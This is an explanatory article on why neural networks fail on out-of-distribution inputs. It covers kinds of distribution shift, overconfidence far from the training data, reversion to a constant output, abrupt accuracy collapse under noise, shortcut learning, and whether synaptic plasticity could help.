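# Catastrophic failure of neural networks on out-of-distribution inputs, and whether synaptic plasticity can mitigate it

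## Distribution shift, and what can still change in a network after training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by training the network on examples and, in most applications, keep them fixed while the network is in use. This works as long as the new inputs resemble the training examples, but often they differ, as when fog settles on a road or a robot picks up a heavier load than any it carried in the simulator. Researchers call a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use *distribution shift*, and an input that would have been very unlikely in training an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input. Under distribution shift, some networks lose a little accuracy and others become useless. One proposed remedy, borrowed from neuroscience, is to let the network's connections keep changing during use,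 as the synapses in a brain do.

Chest X-rays are a well-documented example of the problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. No hospital was relying on the network. On new images from the same two systems, its AUC was 0.931. (AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On images from a third system, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so that estimate is imprecise (0.745 to 0.885), but the difference was statistically significant.

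The gap can be explained by the hospitals' different pneumonia rates. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of images from these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most other regions also revealed the hospital. When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia network on each hospital's patients separately, so that recognising the hospital no longer helped, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Neither is better than the Indiana result, so it is a little misleading to say that the network got worse in Indiana, because it had never been as good at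 finding pneumonia as 0.931 suggested.

A controlled version of the experiment supports this reading. The researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. The network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana when both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The network relied more on the shortcut when it was more useful in training, and so did worse where the shortcut was missing.

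### Weights, activations and freezing

The adjustable numbers in a network are mostly *weights*. A network consists of simple units in layers, and each unit adds up the signals that reach it, multiplying each by the weight of the connection it came through. In the notation of Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, the output of unit $i$ is

$$y_i = \phi\left(\sum_j w_{ij} x_j\right)$$

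where $x_j$ is the signal from unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function that bends the result, for instance by cutting off negative values. The outputs $y_i$ are *activations*. They are different for every input and usually vanish once the network has produced its answer. The weights persist, and whatever the network has learned is in them.

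Training goes through the examples, measures the error in each answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The X-ray network had 6,963,081 parameters (weights and a few other adjustable numbers), all of which were fixed before it processed the first Indiana image. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "train-then-infer" paradigm. Besides being convenient, freezing the weights keeps tests done before release informative afterwards, because a feed-forward network with frozen weights gives the same answer to the same input every time. Changing the weights after release makes those tests less informative.

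### Kinds of shift

Here, $x$ is an input and $y$ is the correct answer to it, not the output of a unit. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ differs between training and use, and researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The definitions below follow Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, with an extension to control, where the network chooses actions.

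In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the correct answer to any given input, described by $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a driving system trained in clear weather may encounter snow, where cars look different but are still cars. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a control example from the video game CoinRun, in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall, still clearing gaps and dodging enemies.

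*Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs that go with each answer, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. It occurs, for example, when a screening network trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a region where disease is much more common. The nearest counterpart in control is a steering network that trains on motorways, where the right action is nearly always to go straight on, and then has to drive in a town with many turnings. Under pure label shift, no individual input needs to be out-of-distribution. Each X-ray still looks ordinary, so a detector that checks inputs one at a time cannot detect that the proportions have changed.

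*Changed dynamics* is a shift in how the world responds to a controller's actions. This response can be written as $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and what the controller has learned depends on it. If a leg motor weakens, the same command from the same posture produces a different movement. The first sensor reading after the damage may look normal, because only the consequence of acting has changed. Perception has no dynamics in this sense, but it can undergo a similar change called *concept shift*, where $p(x)$ stays the same and $p(y \mid x)$ changes. Maharana and colleagues give the example of road-surface features that mean "safe" on a dry day and "unsafe" on a wet one.

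Real cases rarely fall into just one category. The hospitals in the X-ray study differed in their rates of pneumonia, the look of their images, and how those images were labelled. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so the same image could be positive in one dataset and negative in another.

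Plaut argues that engineers can't avoid these failures by training on everything, partly because the world keeps producing situations that did not exist at training time. His other argument, which seems stronger, is that training data can leave open which outcomes are good or bad. For example, a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop might find a vase there. Its training data are equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so however well it learns from them, it needs further information. This applies to networks that adapt in use as much as to frozen ones, because new experience helps only if it contains the missing information.

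Not every failure in use comes from distribution shift, either. One of Plaut's examples is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), only partly supports him. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had deliberately made it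 delay braking for one second. The investigators gave the probable cause as the human operator, who was looking at her phone. An unfamiliar situation started the sequence, but design decisions turned it into a collision, and more adaptable weights in the perception system would not have changed those decisions.

### Two shapes of decline

Most kinds of shift vary in degree, or *severity*. Fog can be thin or thick, and a motor can lose a tenth of its strength or all of it. A network shows *graceful degradation* if its performance falls roughly in proportion to severity. It shows *abrupt failure* if its performance holds up at first and then drops steeply over a small increase in severity.

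The term "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant engineering, where it describes a machine that loses some of its parts and keeps working as well as the remaining parts allow. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) applies it to machine learning, where the aim is to keep the drop in performance as small as possible as data move away from the training distribution. However, a small drop is not the same as a gradual one. Suppose two classifiers both score 90% on clean images and 10% at severity 10. The first loses eight points at every step, while the second stays near 90% up to severity 6 and then falls to 15% at severity 7. The second has the higher average, so it will rank higher on a benchmark that reports averages. An operator may well prefer the first, because its mistakes become gradually more frequent and somebody has time to notice.

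The shape of such curves depends on the units of severity, and stretching the horizontal axis can make any sharp drop look gradual. A claim of abrupt failure is therefore meaningful only if severity is measured on a physical scale, such as metres of visibility or kilograms of load, or on another scale that researchers chose before they saw the results. In control tasks, a single run also often ends in either success or failure, as when a robot stays upright or falls. The success rate over many runs can therefore decline smoothly even when every individual failure was sudden.

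An open US investigation is examining how well Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system detects its own decline in performance. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns nine crashes of cars using the system in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. These are concerns under investigation, not final findings. In July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity of each condition where Tesla knows it. Those figures would show how performance falls as visibility worsens, and a driver who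 is supposed to take over needs a warning while performance is still high.

### What can change while the network is in use

If a network is to behave differently after a shift, something inside it has to differ, and there are broadly three candidates.

It may be only the activations. A *recurrent* network feeds its own earlier activations back in as part of the next input, for example by

$$h_t = \phi(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

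where $h_t$ is its internal state at time $t$ and the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ are fixed. Suppose a walking robot's left foot slips at every step. The state $h_t$ can carry a trace of the slipping, and the next command can take account of it, although no weight has moved. Maharana and colleagues write that a frozen model cannot recover once conditions go beyond what its training anticipated. That is fair for a network without memory. For a recurrent one it is too strong as a general rule, since how far the memory carries it is something one has to measure. The trace does go when someone resets the state, and training must have produced weights that turn it into a useful correction.

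Alternatively, the weights may change by a *local rule*, a formula that uses only information available at the connection, namely the activity on either side of it and sometimes one signal broadcast to the whole network, such as a reward. The simplest is $\Delta w_{ij} = \eta x_j y_i$, where $x_j$ and $y_i$ are the activities on either side of the connection and $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the speed of change. It needs no labels and very little computation. But the formula includes no measure of whether the network's behaviour is improving, so this approach helps only if somebody has found a rule whose changes happen to improve it.

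The remaining option is to keep changing the weights by *gradient steps*, as in training: $\Delta w = -\eta\, \partial L / \partial w$, where $L$ measures how bad the current output is. Each weight moves in a direction that reduces $L$. After training, however, nobody supplies the correct answers, so a classifier has to base $L$ on a substitute, such as how uncertain its own predictions are. A robot is better off because it can compare the movement it predicted with the movement that followed. Gradient steps need not change every weight. Niu and colleagues list methods that update only the normalization layers (which rescale activations), methods that update small added modules called adapters, and others that update everything.

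Niu and colleagues also count a network's hidden states, along with its layers and adapters, as "model state" that can change in use. This grouping is reasonable for their purposes, but it obscures the most important comparison for judging plasticity, which is between networks that change only their hidden states and networks that also change their weights. If a recurrent network with fixed weights copes with a damaged leg as well as a network whose weights change, then the weight changes were not necessary.

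### Synaptic plasticity in brains

A synapse is the junction through which one nerve cell influences another, and synaptic plasticity is the change in its strength with activity. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, the connection between them grows stronger. The simple local rule above is the most direct way to write his idea as a formula. Experiments have since found both *long-term potentiation*, a lasting increase in strength, and *long-term depression*, a lasting decrease, which Hebb did not discuss. Some synapses strengthen if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weaken if it fires just after. Tyulmankov explains that these long-term changes last from hours to years, and that neuroscientists widely regard them as the physical basis of learning and memory. Short-term plasticity lasts from milliseconds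 to minutes. It works partly by changing how readily the sending cell releases its chemical messenger, and may help to filter signals or hold items in working memory.

Synaptic plasticity appeals to engineers because animals keep learning as they act, and an animal with an injured leg commonly finds another way to walk. As far as anyone can tell, synapses adjust mostly using local signals, without a teacher to supply the correct output of every cell. A network with synapse-like rules might therefore adapt to a shift that makes a frozen network fail. However, Tyulmankov points out that while plasticity itself is beyond dispute, its link to learning is less certain, because it is hard to follow even one synapse over time in a behaving animal. Timescales also matter, since a robot that is about to fall has a second or less to respond, and the changes that best fit the textbook account of memory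 last for hours or longer. Evolution also had a very long time to select the rules that brains use, and an engineer who simply writes down Hebb's rule has not yet done any such selection.

### Failure, forgetting and loss of plasticity

*Catastrophic failure* is one of three similar-sounding phrases in this literature that describe different events. It occurs when a network's weights stay fixed but its inputs or surroundings change, and its output becomes useless or the robot it controls falls. By that standard, the X-ray network's drop in performance in Indiana was serious but not catastrophic.

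*Catastrophic forgetting* happens when a network changes its weights to fit new data and overwrites what it needed for the old data. Testing the network on the old data again reveals the loss. Maharana and colleagues note that when a classifier that updates itself during use forgets, it loses general competence as well as performance on an earlier task. Engineers had checked that competence before release, so their checks no longer describe the running network.

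*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. To test for it, researchers train the old network and a freshly initialised one on the same new task and check whether the old one learns more slowly or ends up performing worse. "Plasticity" here means how well a network can still learn, rather than whether its weights change, so a network can lose plasticity even while its weights change at every step. Freezing the weights after training prevents further forgetting and further loss of plasticity for as long as they stay frozen, whereas continuing to update them to avoid catastrophic failure risks both.

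## What a fixed network outputs on unfamiliar inputs

A network with frozen weights performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, whether it is a familiar X-ray, one from another hospital or random static, so it always returns an answer in the same form. Two well-known results about these answers seem to conflict. In one, a classifier's confidence rises towards certainty as inputs move away from the training data. In the other, the outputs drift towards a single noncommittal answer regardless of the input.

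A classifier computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's *confidence*. It depends only on the gaps between logits. With two classes and a gap of $g$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g})$.

### Why confidence can rise towards certainty

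*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves its result for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units output zero, the network's logits are an affine function of the input, $f(z) = Vz + a$, with $V$ and $a$ fixed. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

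Now multiply some input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a ray. A ray that has left a convex region cannot come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$(v_k - v_l) \cdot \alpha x + a_k - a_l$$

where $v_k$ and $v_l$ are rows of $V$. The gap changes linearly with $\alpha$, so one class pulls ahead of the others without limit and its probability tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction. Its only condition is that $V$ has no two identical rows in any region, and a normally trained network would hardly ever violate that.

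Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits far out on some ray is 0.5 times the distance. At distance 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is about 73%. The confidence rises to 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20, although the more distant inputs contain no better evidence for the class. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident classifiers, divides all the logits by a constant. With a constant of 5, the confidence at distance 10 drops to 73%, but at distance 50 it is 99.3% again. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the classifier's confidence on these distant inputs is high.

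Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images by larger and larger factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Pixels have a maximum brightness, so most of the scaled images were invalid, and the theorem does not strictly apply to camera images. But when the researchers clipped the images to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Training the networks to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise helped unevenly. It raised the median factor for digits to $3 \times 10^{15}$, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the factor stayed at 9.9.

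Some inputs, such as time, do grow without limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the theorem to the case where only part of the input grows. Their networks predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. If the scan is held constant, its contribution to the first layer is also constant, so the network behaves like a ReLU network whose only input is time. The networks assigned nearly all the probability to one class within horizons of practical interest, such as a few years beyond the patient's recorded history. To address this, Hoffmann and Klein treat the last layer's weights as uncertain and average the predictions over many plausible values, which makes long-range predictions less overconfident.

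Networks that predict a quantity have no softmax, so the growth shows directly in the output. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, a ReLU network continues in a straight line at roughly the slope it had at the edge, which puts it near 27 at $x = 6$, where the right answer is 36. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so a network made of them did too, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that sigmoid and tanh networks approach a constant exponentially fast. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the architecture behind language models. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but a trained network usually contains units that grow in each direction, and 14 of the 15 GELU networks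 that Rocha and colleagues trained diverged on both sides.

Normalization can stop this growth. A *layer norm* subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks, one layer norm anywhere keeps the average output over random starting weights bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. They also trained ordinary-sized networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with a layer norm explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for the network without one, though the two were nearly equal on small proteins. A bounded output can still be wrong or overconfident,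 since confidence can reach 99.995% even if the logit gap never exceeds 10.

### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often move towards a particular constant as inputs become less familiar. They call it the *optimal constant solution* (OCS), and it is the best single answer for a network that has to ignore its input:

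$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct answers in the training data and $L$ is the training loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the OCS assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. With squared error, it is the average of the training answers. For a network that predicts the mean and spread of a bell curve, the OCS is the mean and spread of all the training answers. Such a network's predictions should therefore be more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs.

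Kang and colleagues tested all three losses on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The shifts included noise, blur, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set, then averaged the probability it gave that each test input came from the test set. This OOD score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the OCS under all three losses.

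Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the score. A test set containing only one kind of training image would score high because it is easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the network should do well on it. The evidence on transformers is also limited. All the image networks were convolutional (they slide the same small filters across the picture), and the only transformer was DistilBERT, a small language model that classified Amazon reviews. To amplify the shift in that test, the researchers kept only the reviews from new users that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the OCS.

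Measurements by Hein and colleagues show the same tendency, but also that it can be incomplete. Their ordinary digit network had an average confidence of 99.1% on digits, 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on noise. Their CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 94.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs to 80.0% on house numbers. Full reversion would have lowered confidence to about 10% in both cases.

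The proposed cause is that the signal from a shifted input weakens as it passes through the layers. A layer with weights $W$ and added constants $b$, called *biases*, turns incoming activations $\phi$ into $\sigma(W\phi + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed function. After training, $W$ responds strongly to activations in only a few directions, and training inputs mostly produce activations in those directions. A shifted input produces activations that lie partly in other directions, so $W\phi$ is smaller. The next layer then receives a weaker signal, which may also be poorly aligned with that layer's weights and so shrink again. If each of three layers passes on half as much as it would for a familiar input, an eighth of the signal is left. The biases do not shrink, so their influence on the output grows.

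For example, suppose that 70% of the training images show class A, and that the biases alone produce a logit gap of 0.85 in favour of A, which gives A a probability of 70%. A typical image of A adds 4 to the gap, raising the probability to 99.2%. If a distribution shift reduces the image's contribution from 4 to 0.5, the probability is only 79%. If the image contributes nothing, the probability is 70%, which is the optimal constant solution (OCS).

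Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated digits and noisy photographs. With more rotation or noise, a smaller share of the activations lay in the main directions of the next weight matrix, and the signal in the later layers shrank. They also calculated what the networks would output if the signal near the end were zero, and it was close to the OCS. The pattern was similar in a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs and in small networks with and without normalization.

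The theory covers only two-class ReLU networks with no biases except at the output, inputs of limited size, and training by infinitely small steps. If these networks are deep and wide enough, training leaves each layer with roughly one direction that carries a signal, and any input whose activations have little component along that direction produces a small output. The theory does not prove that unfamiliar inputs produce such activations. Under the theory, the output bias matches the OCS only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

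Some unfamiliar inputs move a network's outputs away from the OCS. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, did this and produced larger activations than ordinary digits in every layer. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the outputs towards the OCS, but scattering isolated corrupted pixels over them moved the outputs away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise made the photographs unfamiliar but also added texture that the network associated with older faces.

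In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 ImageNet models and rejected the claim that unfamiliar images generally produce smaller activations in the last layer before the logits.

### Size and direction

Separating an input's magnitude from its direction resolves much of the conflict. The networks in Kang and colleagues' theory have no additive constants apart from the output bias, so multiplying an input by ten multiplies the signal by ten. An unfamiliar image of ordinary magnitude may produce only an eighth of the usual signal, but multiplying the image by eight restores the full signal. The same network can therefore revert to a constant output when bounded inputs lose their familiar structure, while its confidence can approach certainty when inputs grow without limit.

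Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results in a similar way, and add that a softmax output cannot diverge because probabilities are bounded. This bound does not explain the drift to a constant, since a bounded probability can still go to 1, as in the theorem. Normalization and the number of input dimensions seem more relevant. Ziomek and colleagues note that when inputs have very many dimensions, most unfamiliar inputs can be fairly ordinary in size, and for these their theory predicts a nearly constant response from a ReLU network.

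Bounded inputs don't guarantee reversion, though. The clipped noise images were valid images that looked nothing like digits or cars, yet the networks were still almost certain about them. Whether the signal shrinks depends on how much of the unfamiliar input lies in the directions the weights respond to, which engineers can rarely predict by looking at the input.

### Detecting failure, and safe defaults

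If an input can grow without limit, a monitor that checks only confidence will miss the problem, because the network is most confident where its predictions are least reliable. Comparing each sensor reading with its range in training takes little computation and does not depend on the network's output. Reversion to the OCS is easier to detect from the output, at least when the classes were about equally common in training, because confidence falls. With unequal classes, the constant output may still have high confidence. A network trained only on the NIH X-rays, with their 1.2% pneumonia rate, would revert to giving a 98.8% probability that a patient had no pneumonia.

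How well confidence works as a detector also varies greatly between networks. When Hein and colleagues used it to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the AUC was 0.85. *Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.276 for the same test on another network trained on CIFAR-10. An AUC below 0.5 means the network was usually more confident about the house numbers than about the CIFAR-10 photographs. The datasets were the same, so the difference must come from the networks and how the researchers trained them.

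Many detectors instead measure how far the activations are from the average for each class. These detectors can also fail when activations are small. Müller and Hein found that plain black or single-colour images often produce small activations, which such a detector can wrongly classify as familiar. Rescaling all activation vectors to the same length before measuring the distance consistently improved detection.

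*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to detect harmful shifts, for networks that classify the rows of a table using labelled examples supplied with each query. The method briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original answers on a new batch while staying correct on some familiar, labelled examples. These two aims conflict less when the batch is harmfully shifted than when it is familiar, so the error on the labelled examples ends up lower, which triggers the alarm. The supporting theorem applies only to very distant data, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it, although the predicted drop in conflict appeared on nine of them. Results about very distant data evidently need separate testing at the moderate shifts that most systems encounter.

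A network trained with squared error outputs only a number, so when it reverts to the training average, nothing marks the output as unreliable. Rocha and colleagues argue that reversion is in this respect more dangerous than divergence, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than a value that is clearly diverging. That seems right where a person or a range check monitors the output.

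In classification, designers can make the constant output a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. Abstaining is therefore the best action under the OCS, so a network that reverts to the OCS will abstain. As the shift grew on four image datasets, these networks abstained more often and received more reward than ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained, by a widening margin. The caution comes entirely from the choice of rewards. If the reward for a wrong answer were −0.1, the average reward for naming a class would be +0.01, and the same network would revert to guessing.

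An ordinary classifier could also abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%, where answering and abstaining have equal expected reward. This works only if its confidence is accurate on shifted data. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 80.0% on house numbers, but its answers were all wrong because none of its ten classes was a number.

Language models have a similar default, and developers can influence it. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that models facing unfamiliar questions fall back on the kind of response that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) rewarded for unfamiliar examples. Depending on the reward scheme, the models guessed randomly or abstained. Abstaining is useful only if a person or another system can take over the decision. A walking robot has to keep moving its legs, and a constant motor command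 may be enough to make it fall.

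## How accuracy falls as the shift grows

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, measured a clear case of abrupt failure. They added random noise to handwritten digits from MNIST in ten steps, each raising the noise's standard deviation by 0.08 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained networks on clean digits and on digits with the first level of noise, then tested them at every level.

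### Noisy digits

A small network with plain training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, classified 77.8% of digits correctly at level 4, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. Random guessing would score 10%. A ResNet-50, a standard image network with nearly 70 times as many parameters, scored 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8%. The larger network failed at a larger shift, but it still lost 29 percentage points between levels 5 and 6.

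These figures are averages over three of 20 networks with different starting weights and training settings, which the researchers chose for having the highest accuracy at level 4. Some of the three were probably lucky at level 4, which exaggerates the drop that follows. An engineer would also need labelled images at level 4 to choose networks this way. The drop still appears without this selection. The plain networks that did best on clean digits scored 97.3% at level 2, 82.7% at level 3, 48.4% at level 4 and 22.0% at level 5, so their accuracy fell just as steeply and about one level earlier.

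Li and colleagues also tried more than 20 training methods designed to cope with unseen conditions. In their main comparison, all eight alternatives beat plain training at level 6 on the small network, but only two did on the ResNet-50. Mixup, which trains on blends of images, did far better than plain training on the small network, scoring 93.2% at level 4 and 69.2% at level 6, but far worse than plain training on the ResNet-50, scoring 85.4% and 26.6%. It would be hard to recommend any of these methods without testing it on the network and at the severity in question.

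Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled the noise levels in between. Adding extreme examples to the training data was less reliable for other shifts. Training on upright and steeply rotated digits did not guarantee good results at mild rotations. With photographs altered to simulate low light, adding the darkest level to the training data reduced accuracy even on the unaltered photographs.

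### How a smooth change gives a steep curve

Nothing inside the network has to break suddenly for accuracy to collapse. Define an image's *margin* as the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits. The network is right when the margin is positive. Now suppose that the margins of the test images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that their mean is 2 minus the severity $s$. The share of images still classified correctly is

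$$\text{accuracy}(s) = \Phi\left(\frac{2 - s}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Accuracy is 97.7% at severity 1, 84.1% at severity 1.5 and 50% at severity 2. The mean margin falls at a constant rate throughout. The first unit of severity costs about 2 points because hardly any margins are near zero yet, and the next unit costs 48 because most of them arrive there together.

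The numbers in this example are invented, but if each noise level counts as half a unit of severity, the curve is surprisingly close to the one for the plain networks that did best on clean digits:

| Noise level | Standard deviation of noise | Measured accuracy (%) | Margin example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
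| 4 | 0.32 | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 22.0 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 12.9 | 2.3 |

The two differ at the end because a network that can only guess still gets a tenth of the digits right, which the example ignores. The agreement shows that a steady internal decline is enough to produce a drop of this size, but it doesn't prove that the margins behaved this way, since the study did not report them.

A wider spread of margins makes accuracy fall more gradually. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, accuracy is 84.1% at severity 0, 69.1% at severity 1 and 50% at severity 2, but the network is also much worse on clean images. To have both high clean accuracy and a gradual decline, a network needs margins that are widely spread and also large on average compared with how fast the shift reduces them.

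The spread of the margins can also change with severity. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues about CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match web images with their captions. As corruption grew, CLIP's internal codes for different images became more alike, both within a class and between classes. If the mean and the spread of the margins shrink by the same factor, accuracy does not change, although confidence falls. Accuracy drops only when the mean shrinks faster than the spread, so it could follow either shape of curve even if the internal codes collapse smoothly.

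In practice, accuracy can decline gradually. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) used an image generator to make realistic images that moved away from the training set in controlled steps. For many classifiers, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the average distance from a test image to its nearest training image increased. Doubling the training set without widening its range of images made almost no difference. Randomly altering the training images slowed the decline, but accuracy still dropped by around 10 points. One plausible reason the decline was gentler than with pixel noise is that the generator changed each image differently, whereas pixel noise damages the same kind of detail in every image.

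### Shortcuts

The margins of many images can fall at the same time if they all depend on the same fragile feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe how networks come to rely on such features, through what they call *shortcuts*. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on new data from the training distribution but fails when conditions change. In their simplest example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

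Shape, position and the number of white pixels would all have separated the training images. The data don't identify shape as the intended rule, so the rule a network learns depends on its architecture and training. A convolutional network could not have used position in this way, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Ordinary photographs can also be classified by more than one rule. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The pneumonia network that could recognise hospitals is another example.

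Training favours the features that best predict the answer, whether or not they will still be useful after a shift. In the noisy-digit study, heat maps suggested that a plainly trained network relied on small local details of the strokes, while a network trained by CAD, the best method at the highest noise level, relied more on the overall form of the digit. Both were highly accurate on clean digits, but noise destroys local details first, so the plain network failed sooner. This explanation fits the accuracy figures, although heat maps are only a rough guide to what a network uses and the comparison involved one network of each kind.

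A shortcut can also fail with no gradual decline to measure, since a cow is either on grass or not. If nearly every cow in the test set is on grass, average accuracy barely drops, so researchers also report accuracy on the worst-performing group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports 57.3% for the worst group after ordinary training on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Kumar then applied a fixed disturbance to the training images and noted which predictions flipped. Predictions rarely flipped for images that fit the shortcut, but flipped far more often for the exceptions, which the network had learned more or less one by one. Giving those exceptions more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% possible with hand-labeled groups.

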